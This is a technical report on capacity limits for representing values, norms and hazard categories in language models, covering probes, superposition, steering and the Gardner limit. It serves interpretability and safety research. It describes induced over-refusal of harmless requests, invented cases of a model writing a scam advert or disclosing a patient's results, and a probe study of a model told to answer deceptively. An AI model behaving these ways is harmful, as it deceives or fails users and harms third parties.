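# Capacity limits on how many values, norms and hazard concepts a neural network can keep separable

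## Concepts, activations and width

A language model turns text into fixed-length lists of numbers. Whatever the model represents about a message (that it is in French, that it concerns a medical record, that the sender wants to deceive somebody) has to fit into these lists. Capacity theory describes how many separate things such a list can carry, or the network's weights can store, before they interfere with each other. The physicists John Hopfield and Elizabeth Gardner worked out the classic limits in the 1980s for networks far simpler than today's, and researchers who study the internals of language models have added others since 2022. These limits matter for AI safety because people want models to tell apart a great many values, social norms and kinds of harm, some of which differ only in a detail.

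### Activation vectors and features

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The number of entries in this vector is the width, written d. Engineers choose the width before training, and it stays fixed. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses three much-studied models, OpenAI's GPT-2 (width 768), a Gemma model from Google (2,304) and a Llama model from Meta (4,096).

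One might expect each entry to stand for one concept, but single entries usually respond to several unrelated things. The prevailing account is that concepts are directions instead. A list of d numbers is also an arrow in a space of d dimensions, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own arrow and that the arrows add up. A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents, whether or not it has to do with safety: "is a question", "mentions dogs", "asks for private data". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

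x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The activation vector is x, and m is the number of features the model represents. Each z measures how strongly one feature is present in the text, and is zero if the feature is absent. Each a is a representation vector, which a feature adds to the activation when it is present. For any one text, nearly all the z's are zero, and k is the number of active features, meaning those with a nonzero z.

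Researchers can also add such an arrow by hand while the model runs, which they call steering. In a well-known case, they increased the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

The idea that networks represent features as directions grew out of early word-vector models, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as if a single direction represented a change of gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, which a single direction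 cannot represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for typical language models, but also cites repeated findings of single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and that change the model's behaviour when researchers shift its activations along them. A count of features per dimension therefore holds for concepts that behave like directions, and there is no guarantee that every value does.

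Whether a probe finds a feature also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for a direction separating black stones from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for a direction separating "my stones" from "your stones" reached 99%. Someone who fails to find a direction for honesty may likewise have defined the concept in the wrong way.

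### Probes, interference and superposition

A probe reads one feature from the activation vector. It is a fixed list of d numbers, each of which is multiplied by the matching entry of the activation vector. The sum of these products is the reading, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Later layers of the network can read features in much the same way, since an artificial neuron starts by computing the same kind of sum.

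Interference is the part of a probe's reading that comes from features other than the one the probe is for. It arises whenever another active feature's representation vector is not perpendicular to the probe. Positive interference raises the reading and can make an absent feature seem present, while negative interference lowers it and can mask a feature that is present.

A layer of width 2 is enough to show both. In an invented example, "recruitment" has the representation vector (1, 0), "scam" has (0.5, 1) and "official wording" has (0.5, −1). An obvious probe for scams is (0.4, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the scam vector and is scaled to give exactly 1 for a scam on its own. Another candidate is (0, 1).

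| Text | Features present | Activation | Correct reading | Probe (0.4, 0.8) | Probe (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest job advert | recruitment | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Job scam | recruitment, scam | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Fake tax letter | scam, official wording | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first probe reads 0.4 on the honest advert instead of 0, entirely because of interference from recruitment. An operator who flags everything above 0.3 would flag the advert. The second probe removes this interference because it is perpendicular to the recruitment arrow. Garg and colleagues use a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature to make the same point, that readings can be perfect even when the features' arrows overlap, provided each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's arrow. A probe therefore doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature it reads.

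This fix fails once the third feature, official wording, is added. In two dimensions, only (0, 0) is perpendicular to both recruitment and official wording, so any working scam probe must also pick up at least one of them. In the last row, official wording contributes −1, which completely cancels the scam feature's contribution. Worse, the fake tax letter and the honest advert now have the same activation, so no probe or other method of reading the activation can tell them apart.

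Three features in two dimensions is a case of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so when m exceeds d some of the arrows must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition that also requires a single method of reading to recover every feature to within a stated error, on average over the inputs. (That survey reverses the notation used here, with d for the number of features and m for the width.) The definition concerns directions, not individual entries. If two features lie on perpendicular arrows and both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, every entry responds to both features, but the arrows still don't overlap and nothing is lost.

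Superposition can work because most features are absent most of the time. The scam probe (0, 1) is wrong only when official wording is present, and its average error stays small if official scams are rare. The number of features a layer can hold this way depends heavily on k, and the later section on superposed features gives the bounds.

### Values, norms and hazards

The features that matter most for safety include values, norms and hazard categories. A value, such as honesty, is a consideration that counts for or against a response. A norm is a narrower judgement about an action in a situation, such as "do not reveal a patient's record to a relative". A hazard category is a group of requests that could do the same kind of harm, such as employment scams.

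Norms are especially awkward to represent because small changes in the situation can reverse them. In *NormBank*, a collection of norms by Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), a customer in a café may drink coffee but the barista on shift may not. The paper's waiter example shows more clearly that the verdict depends on the combination of role and setting. Drinking soda at work is normally fine, and so is a waiter drinking soda, but a waiter drinking soda while at work is not.

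If the directions for two such concepts overlap too much, the model can mistake either one for the other. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote pairs of requests that differ only in the harm. One request asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis at scale in a hidden indoor operation, and its partner asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. In the pairs they kept, the models they tested refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so the models could tell them apart. The researchers then took the part of the activation specific to one hazard category and added it to the activations for harmless requests. With the component for illegal activity added, Qwen2.5-7B refused 7.1% of the harmless requests it had answered before. The researchers added this component deliberately, but interference with the same direction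 and strength would have the same effect.

A model can also make the opposite error and miss a hazard. For example, a user might ask for an advert for remote work in which each applicant pays for a "training kit" before the first day. Nearly everything in the request is ordinary recruitment, and if the recruitment features push the reading for employment scams below its threshold, the model writes a convincing advert that helps the fraud. The same can happen with norms. If a daughter asks a clinic's assistant for her mother's test results so that she can look after her, a model that doesn't separate care for the family from care for the patient hands over the results.

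### How many concepts people have listed

The short lists come from psychology. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them. The revised Moral Foundations Theory has six entries: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other list has 20 human values, 19 from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's refined theory and one, on objectivity, that later researchers added. For hazards, Park and colleagues use the categories of CatQA, a set of harmful questions from 2024. CatQA has 55 subcategories, five in each of 11 categories. Employment scams come under "economic harm", along with market manipulation and investment scams.

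Lists drawn from observed behaviour are much longer. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations where users had asked it something subjective. They ended up with 3,307 values. A few are common ("helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of the conversations), but three quarters of them each appear less than 0.04% of the time. Many entries are narrow variants of one idea, such as "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy".

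Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reports the latest figures, from July 2026. Researchers merged values with similar meanings, which shortened the list from 3,307 to 339. They then labelled 309,815 new conversations with the shorter list and looked for the few axes along which the values vary together. The best four, including warmth against rigour and deference against caution, captured 15% of the variation. Some of the other 85% is presumably labelling noise, but a model that tracked only those four axes would still miss most of the information in the labels.

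The inventories of norms are even longer. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers 104,000 everyday situations and collected 292,000 "rules of thumb", each a judgement of an action ("It is rude to run a blender at 5am"). About 260,000 are distinct, and they reflect only English-speaking North America. NormBank has 155,423 norms for 70,215 situations, but outside evaluators, by majority vote, marked only around half of a checked sample as fully correct.

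| Inventory | Entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations (revised) | 6 | Abootorabi and colleagues |
| Schwartz values, extended | 20 | Abootorabi and colleagues |
| CatQA hazards | 11 categories, 55 subcategories | Park and colleagues |
| Claude's values, merged | 339 | Anthropic |
| Claude's values, full list | 3,307 | Huang and colleagues |
| NormBank norms | 155,423 | Ziems and colleagues |
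| Social Chemistry rules of thumb | 292,000 (260,000 distinct) | Forbes and colleagues |

These are counts of labels that people or models have written, and nobody has found 260,000 separate norm features inside a network. A norm may not need its own direction. Ziems and colleagues build each norm from an average of 2.63 conditions, such as a role, a setting, an age or a time of day. A network that represents these conditions could work out many of the verdicts from them, using fewer directions but more computation. The long lists are therefore better read as a generous estimate of how many distinctions somebody might want a model to draw.

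### The example model

The worked examples throughout this report use a model with a width of 4,096 and one million features, 50 of which are active at once.

The width is that of a real model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The other two numbers are assumptions based on work with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long dictionary. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and chose 50 as the number of active entries. An older design needed around 150 active entries for a reconstruction that was no better. The dictionaries that *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* uses for Gemma average between 59 and 141 active entries, depending on the layer.

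The figure of one million is even less certain. The Llama dictionaries have about 32,000 or 128,000 entries, while other teams have built dictionaries with up to 16 million for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger dictionaries can contain more specific features. In their larger dictionary, He and colleagues found an entry for Brexit, where the closest match in the smaller ones was a general entry for historical movements. The number of features found therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, and the true number for any model is unknown.

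With these numbers, the example model has 244 features per dimension, and any one input activates one feature in 20,000. If the model had nothing else to represent, each of Claude's 3,307 values could have its own perpendicular direction, with 789 dimensions left over. The distinct rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 could not, because there would be about 63 of them per dimension. But the model also has to represent grammar, place names, programming syntax and everything else that appears in text. The 3,307 values make up a third of one percent of a million features, so most of the features that could interfere with a probe for honesty have nothing to do with values.

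## What it means for two concepts to be separable

The number of values that can fit into 4,096 dimensions depends on when two values count as separate. Researchers use at least five tests for this, and the same pair of concepts can pass one and fail another.

1. *Sortable*: some probe and threshold put every text with the concept on one side and every text without it on the other.
2. *Sortable with a margin*: in addition, every activation lies at least a distance κ from the boundary, so noise shorter than κ cannot change a verdict.
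3. *Readable*: a probe's reading stays within a fixed error ε of the correct value (1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent), whatever else is active, up to k features in total.
4. *Editable*: adding some vector to the activation changes this concept's reading by 1 and every other concept's reading by no more than a stated tolerance.
5. *Used*: the model's output changes when the concept changes in the activation.

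If a concept is readable with an error below one half, it is also sortable with a margin, because a threshold at 0.5 classifies every text correctly. The converse is false, and there is a counterexample in a layer of width 2.

### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues consider a layer with three features, A, B and C, whose representation vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Small networks sometimes learn this arrangement during training. If each feature's own vector serves as its probe, each feature that is present lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5.

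| Features present | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When at most two features are present, each present feature reads at least 0.5 and each absent one at most 0, so a threshold of 0.25 separates them with a margin of 0.25. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. If the features were "asks for a drug dose", "the user is a child" and "wants to keep it secret", the model would miss them only in requests that combined all three.

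No arrangement of the arrows can give all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features their own region, because three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) make this point in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* about classifiers that can give one input several labels.

The three features do worse on readability, even with at most two present. The best probe for A is (0.67, 0), which reads 0.33 when A and B are present and −0.67 when B and C are. Both readings are off by 0.67, so always guessing 0.5 would give a smaller worst error. Adding a constant to the reading reduces the worst error to 0.33, which is still coarse.

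An edit also cannot change A's reading without changing B's or C's. The edit vector would have to be perpendicular to the probes for both B and C, and the only such vector in the plane is (0, 0). If an operator adds A's vector to the activation for a text that contains B, B's reading falls from 1 to 0.5 and stays above the threshold. If the text contains both B and C, the same edit reduces the activation to zero, which erases both concepts.

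We can't tell from the geometry whether the model uses A. If the later layers use only the second entry of the activation, to which A contributes nothing, then A doesn't affect the output, even though a probe would still find it.

How well a feature can be read also depends on the method used to read it. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, two features share a single dimension, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. Two neurons, one passing on only positive values and the other only negative ones, read both features correctly unless they occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, both occur in one text in 10,000, and the neurons recover 99% of each feature's variance. A linear reading recovers half of it, however rare the features are. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call such features non-linearly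 superposed. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that earlier work had often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of representation vectors. Linear accessibility concerns how well probes can read the activation, and is the third test above applied to all m features at once. The arrows at 120 degrees satisfy linear representation, but no linear probe gets within 0.67 of the right value on every text with two features.

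A more elaborate method searches for the sparsest set of features that adds up to the activation, and it needs much less width than linear probes do (the section on activation vectors gives the bounds). But a neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does, so accessibility better indicates what the next layer can pick up in one step.

To see what accessibility demands, write a for representation vectors and b for probes. The reading for feature i is

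bᵢ · x = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all other features j.

Here, bᵢ · aⱼ is the sum of products of feature i's probe, bᵢ, and feature j's representation vector, aⱼ. For an accurate reading, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1, and bᵢ · aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other feature j. So each probe, like the scam probe earlier, must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The formula doesn't include the angles between probes or between representation vectors.

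To illustrate the cat-and-happy example from Garg and colleagues with invented numbers, let cat have the representation vector (1, 0) and happy (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably. The cat probe must give 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector, so it is (1, −0.75). The happy probe must do the reverse, so it is (0, 1.25).

A text about a happy cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8). The cat probe gives 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, and the happy probe gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A text about a happy dog has the activation (0.6, 0.8), for which the cat probe gives 0 and the happy probe gives 1. All four readings are exact, even though the two probes are 127 degrees apart rather than perpendicular.

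Steering with a concept's probe instead of its representation vector can change other concepts too. Adding cat's representation vector raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happy reading. Adding the cat probe raises the cat reading by 1.56 but lowers the happy reading by 0.94, so the text becomes more about cats and loses nearly all its happiness. Similarly, steering along a probe trained for honesty could disturb other values, even if the probe measures honesty perfectly.

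Reading overlapping concepts exactly reduces the margin, which is the distance from the activations to the boundary. The cat probe has length 1.25, so it magnifies noise by a quarter and has a margin of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for perpendicular features. If the overlap between the two representation vectors rose from 0.6 to 0.99, the probe would need a length of 7.1 and the margin would shrink to 0.07.

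Garg and colleagues give a more extreme version of the example. They start with a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature, plus two spare ones. They add a multiple of the first spare to every representation vector and the same multiple of the second spare to every probe. If the multiple is three, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction), while each feature's probe has a similarity of only 0.1 with its own representation vector. The readings remain accurate in a wide enough layer because the two spares are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the other vectors. So finding that the vectors for two values point in almost the same direction doesn't by itself prove that the model confuses those values. But this construction depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that when all lengths are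 close to 1 and the error is small, each probe points in nearly the same direction as its own feature's representation vector, and the representation vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

Accessibility is a demanding standard in one respect, because it covers every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in text, whereas training rewards low average error on real text. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia. The network arranged the words so that "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas". This interference helps on average because the two words tend to appear together. On a page that mentions December but not Christmas, it is an error that a threshold has to filter out.

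### Why a boundary alone is too weak

A network can keep any number of concepts separable if it can place its activations anywhere and any margin, however small, is enough. Suppose a million labels each have their own activation, spaced evenly around a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of these points from all the others, so two dimensions are enough to pick out any single label. But each point lies only about 10⁻¹¹ of the circle's radius from its line. The number format bfloat16, which many language models use, can round a coordinate by up to 0.4%, an error hundreds of millions of times larger than that margin.

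The same trick works for sets of labels. Each label gets a number t, and its probe is the point (t, t², …, t²ᵏ) on the moment curve. The label's reading, including a bias, is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the entries of the activation. Switching on a chosen set of at most k labels requires a polynomial that is positive at their numbers and negative at all the others.

Such a polynomial is easy to write down. Take labels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that 2 and 5 should be on:

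p(t) = 0.5 − (t − 2)² (t − 5)²

At 2 and 5 the product is zero and the reading is 0.5. At 3 and 4 the reading is −3.5, at 1 and 6 it is −15.5, and it keeps falling outside that range. The highest power of t is 4, so four dimensions and a bias are enough for any pair, no matter how many labels there are. Dividing each polynomial by the size of its constant term makes the bias the same for every set. Each additional active label adds one squared factor and two dimensions. For the example model's 50 active features, 100 dimensions and a bias would be enough, whether the model has one million features or one billion.

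Grivas and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with 2k + 1 columns of weights because they count the bias as a column. They build their layer from sines and cosines, which places the labels along a closed curve in many dimensions. With a million labels and k = 50, the hardest sets have every second label on along a stretch of the curve. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how fast a sum of waves can oscillate, implies that the margin for such a set is less than 10⁻³⁸⁰ times the activation's length, a factor too small to store as a standard 64-bit floating-point number.

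Real label sets are less extreme. One task that Grivas and colleagues tested was assigning up to 50 of 20,000 subject headings to biomedical abstracts. For each of 10,000 test abstracts, they checked whether any activation could produce its exact set of headings. With an ordinary output layer of width 25, this was possible for only 880. Adding the 101 fixed wave columns raised the number to 9,995, but only 8,174 sets could also tolerate noise of length 1 (each entry of the activation could range from −10,000 to 10,000). Making all 10,000 sets this robust took 201 columns, 100 of them trainable, while 200 were enough in an ordinary layer. So at the widths they tried, the construction saved no width when every set had to tolerate this noise.

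The construction also relies on free placement, meaning that the activation for each set of labels can be chosen independently. Linear representation does not allow this, because the activation for a set is the sum of its members' vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must then grow almost as fast as the square of k, even if the probes only have to classify correctly, without a margin.

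Concepts with tiny margins are also hard to compute with. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study when a network can compute whether two features are both present. Norms often require this step, as with the waiter who may not drink soda while at work. If the readings for "waiter" and "at work" are both within 0.1 of their true values (0 or 1), their sum is at least 1.8 when both hold and at most 1.2 otherwise, so the next neuron can tell the cases apart. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the two features are merely sortable, there may be no boundary that separates the cases where both hold from the rest, even after another layer of neurons has processed the activation. For these reasons, anyone who wants a useful count of separable concepts has to fix a margin or an error in advance, as Gardner did with κ in the formula in the next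 section.

### Whether the model uses the difference

A probe can be accurate without telling us anything about the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model has formed a representation, which probes can establish, from whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to establish. A common intervention is to find the direction a probe reads, remove it from the activations and measure how the model's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this method to Elazar and colleagues. According to the same paper, a probe can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on random labels for the same words.

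*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively to factual statements. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

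Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features to see how the model's answers changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for 16 random ones. Yet deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as deleting the features on both lists. A developer who checked only the probe would have judged the less effective edit to be the stronger one. This result covers one concept in one model, and the probe was still of some use. When the researchers also took into account how active each feature was, deleting the features they selected flipped 17.6% of answers.

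Models differ in how much a direction that predicts a concept also affects the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a word to its broader category. In two Llama models, these directions predicted the category fairly well and influenced which word the model produced. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the category just as well, but pushing along them had little effect on the output.

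Probes can miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image patches showing the objects, but changing those patches' activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. A safety team that finds no readable direction for a hazard therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

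## How many labelled situations one concept can fit (the Gardner limit)

A company that runs an assistant might list situations and label each one "disclose" or "do not disclose". The model produces an activation vector for each situation, and a probe for "disclose" has to read above its threshold for the first group and below it for the second. If the labels follow from features the model represents, one probe may classify any number of situations correctly. Labels assigned at random are harder to reproduce. The Gardner limit is the length of the longest randomly labelled list that one probe can typically classify correctly. For a layer of width d, it is about 2d, and less if the probe also needs a margin.

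### Cover's count

The information theorist Thomas Cover found the 2d in 1965 by counting. With P situations there are 2^P possible labellings, because each situation can be a yes or a no. A probe with a threshold of zero sorts the activations with a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Let C(P, d) be the number of labellings that some such probe produces. (A nonzero threshold acts like one extra entry in the activation that always equals 1, so it raises d by one.)

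Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, gives the proof, which adds the situations one at a time. Take all the labellings that a probe can produce for the first P − 1 activations, then place a new activation among them. For some of these labellings, the boundary can turn until it runs exactly through the new activation without crossing an old one. Tilting it slightly one way or the other then gives the new activation either label, so one old labelling becomes two. For the rest, the new activation lies firmly on one side, and one labelling stays one. A boundary that has to run through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so the number of labellings that double is C(P − 1, d − 1). This gives

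C(P, d) = C(P − 1, d) + C(P − 1, d − 1),

and the solution is twice a sum of binomial coefficients:

C(P, d) = 2 × Σ (P − 1 choose i), for i from 0 to d − 1.

Four messages are enough to show which labellings a linear threshold cannot produce. A judge and a friend each receive one formal message and one casual one. The messages form the corners of a square, with formality on one axis and the recipient on the other. There are P = 4 messages, and the two axes plus a threshold give d = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The missing two are "the tone suits the recipient" and its opposite. The suitable messages (formal to the judge, casual to the friend) lie on one diagonal of the square and the unsuitable ones lie on the other, and no straight line can separate the two pairs. Cruciani shows that three threshold units arranged in two layers handle this pattern easily.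 Cover's count applies only to one linear readout of one layer, and a deeper network can do more.

The figure 2d comes from the share of labellings that a probe can produce, which is C(P, d) divided by 2^P. This share equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If P is no larger than d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so the share is 100%. If P = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and getting at most d − 1 heads is exactly as likely as getting at least d, so the share is one half.

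The drop is steep in a wide layer. At the example model's width of 4,096, a probe can produce every labelling of up to 4,096 situations. It can produce 98% of the labellings for 8,000 situations, half for 8,192 and about 1% for 8,400.

The count doesn't depend on where the activations lie, provided they are in general position, meaning that no d of them share a flat surface through the origin. Otherwise the count is lower. Training can therefore change which labellings are readable by rearranging the activations, but it can't raise their number above the general-position count.

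### Gardner's volume of probes

Cover's count includes boundaries that almost touch an activation, which the previous section showed to be of little use. Elizabeth Gardner's method, from the late 1980s, can exclude them by requiring a margin. It calculates the size of the set of probes that label every situation in a fixed list correctly.

The calculation assumes random data. The entries of each activation are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The probe has length 1, so its reading on a random activation typically has magnitude about 1. A probe passes if its reading is at least κ for every "yes" situation and at most −κ for every "no" situation.

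All probes of length 1 form a sphere in d dimensions. Each labelled situation rules out part of the sphere, exactly half when κ is zero. Gardner's V is the fraction of the sphere that remains after all P situations. V shrinks exponentially as the list grows, so the useful quantity is (ln V)/d. In a wide layer, (ln V)/d is nearly the same for every random list, so its average over lists describes a typical list.

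The average depends on the overlap q, the cosine similarity between two probes drawn at random from the surviving region. With few situations the region is large and q is near 0. As situations accumulate, the surviving probes resemble one another more and more, and q approaches 1. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A Note on the Capacity of the Binary Perceptron*, state the result for zero margin, and Cruciani derives the version with κ. In this report's notation it is

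(ln V)/d = min over q of [α × E[ln H((κ + √q t)/√(1 − q))] + q/(2(1 − q)) + ½ ln(1 − q)].

Here α is the load P/d, t is a standard normal variable, E is the average over t, and H(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds s. The first term measures how much the labels shrink the set of probes that fit. For any new situation, the surviving probes' outputs share a common part, √q t, and differ in the rest. H is the fraction of these probes that clear the margin. The last two terms come from the geometry of the sphere.

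The capacity follows from letting q approach 1. The whole expression then behaves like

[1 − α × E(κ + t)₊²] / (2(1 − q)),

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the bracket is positive, the expression shoots up near q = 1, so the minimum lies at some smaller q and a region of working probes survives. If the bracket is negative, the expression falls to minus infinity, and V is zero. The changeover comes at

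α(κ) = 1 / E(κ + t)₊² = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)],

where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ and φ(κ) is the height of the bell curve at κ.

| Margin κ | Situations per dimension | Situations in the example model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 3,937 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2,128 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 820 |

With no margin, the formula reproduces Cover's value of 2. A margin of 1 reduces the capacity by almost three quarters. That margin is small compared with the activations, which have a length of about 64 at this width. Noise of length just over 1 could change a classification if it pointed straight at the boundary, while noise in a random direction would need to be about as long as the activation.

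Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, give a shorter derivation that makes it easier to see why margins reduce capacity so much. They build the probe as a weighted sum of the labelled activations. For any one situation, the other terms in the sum add a random amount z to the probe's reading, counted as positive if it favours the correct label. If z is at least the margin κ, the situation gets a weight of zero. Otherwise, its weight equals the shortfall, κ − z. In suitable units, the probe's fixed length limits the sum of squared shortfalls to 1 per dimension. With no margin, half the situations fall short and the mean squared shortfall over all of them is ½, so the probe can fit two situations per dimension. With a margin of 1, 84% fall short and the mean is 1.92, so it can fit only about 0.52 per dimension.

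This argument treats the weights as independent of the activations, which they aren't. Clark and Sompolinsky show that it still gives the correct capacity because of a symmetry of the problem, and they confirm this with a calculation that accounts for the dependence.

### What mathematicians have proved

Cover's count is a theorem, but Gardner derived her limit with the replica method, a technique from physics that is reliable but not rigorous. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the limit in 2002 for probes whose weights can take any value. According to Brice Huang's *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (2024), the proofs now cover every margin of zero or more. They rely on convexity, meaning that if two probes get every situation right, so does any mixture of the two.

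That argument fails for binary weights, where each entry of the probe is either +1 or −1, because a mixture of two probes isn't usually a valid probe. Counting probes still gives an upper limit. There are 2^d binary probes, and each random situation rules out half of them on average, so with more than d situations the expected number of probes that fit them all falls below one. The true threshold is lower, because a few lists of situations that very many probes fit inflate the average. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted in 1989 that it is about 0.833 situations per dimension.

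Altschuler and Tikhomirov come close to this number using Gardner's formula. At a load of 0.847, the formula gives a surviving share of the sphere smaller than 1 in 2^d for a typical list. The 2^d binary probes are all points on that sphere, and random data have no preferred direction, so on average fewer than one probe lies in the surviving region.

Jian Ding and Nike Sun showed that lists below the threshold have a solution, and Huang showed that lists above it do not, but each result depended on an unproved inequality about an explicit function. In July 2026, Shmalo proved both inequalities in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* using interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. The threshold is therefore 0.8330786, whether the activations' entries follow a bell curve or are each +1 or −1.

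In the example model, a binary probe can therefore fit about 3,412 arbitrary verdicts, compared with 8,192 for an unrestricted one. Limiting each weight to one bit removes a little more than half the capacity, but a binary probe stores more verdicts per bit, 0.83 compared with at most 0.125 for a probe with 16-bit weights.

### Situations per concept, and how many concepts

The figure of 8,192 for the example model is the number of arbitrarily labelled situations that each concept can fit, not the number of concepts the model can hold. Every concept has its own probe with 4,096 weights, so adding a probe for loyalty doesn't reduce the number of situations the probe for honesty can fit. Each of the 3,307 values from Claude's conversations could have its own set of coin-toss verdicts on the same 8,000 or so situations, about 27 million verdicts in total. The verdicts are stored in the probes'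 weights, and the activations only need to be in general position. Together the probes would have 13.5 million weights, less than 0.2% of the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model.

For longer lists, probes can produce a huge number of labellings, though these are a tiny share of the total. For a million situations, Cover's formula gives about 2^38,000 labellings that some probe can produce, a number with more than 11,000 digits. Each is a possible concept. But a million situations have 2^1,000,000 labellings in all, so probes can produce only about 1 in 2^962,000 of them. Many of the labellings they can produce also differ from each other on only one situation.

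Whether the limit matters for a value therefore depends on how much its verdicts follow a pattern. NormBank covers 70,215 situations, which is 17 per dimension at a width of 4,096, and Social Chemistry 101 started from 104,000, or 25 per dimension. If the verdicts in either collection were random, no probe could get them all right. But if "rude" has its own representation vector and interference is small, a single probe can sort all 104,000 situations and any number of further ones. The limit becomes an obstacle where people have settled verdicts case by case, such as which substances a country controls, which exceptions a platform has granted over the years, or which of a hospital's forms a relative may see. One probe in the example model could not reproduce a patternless list of 10,000 such verdicts, though later layers could still do so by combining several readings.

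Anyone who tests a probe should also keep the lower figure in mind. With up to 4,096 texts in general position, some probe fits every possible labelling, including a meaningless one. Perfect accuracy on the texts used to fit the probe is then no evidence that the model represents the concept. (How many examples a probe needs before it sorts new situations correctly is a matter for the section on learning values from examples.)

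### Uncommon hazards

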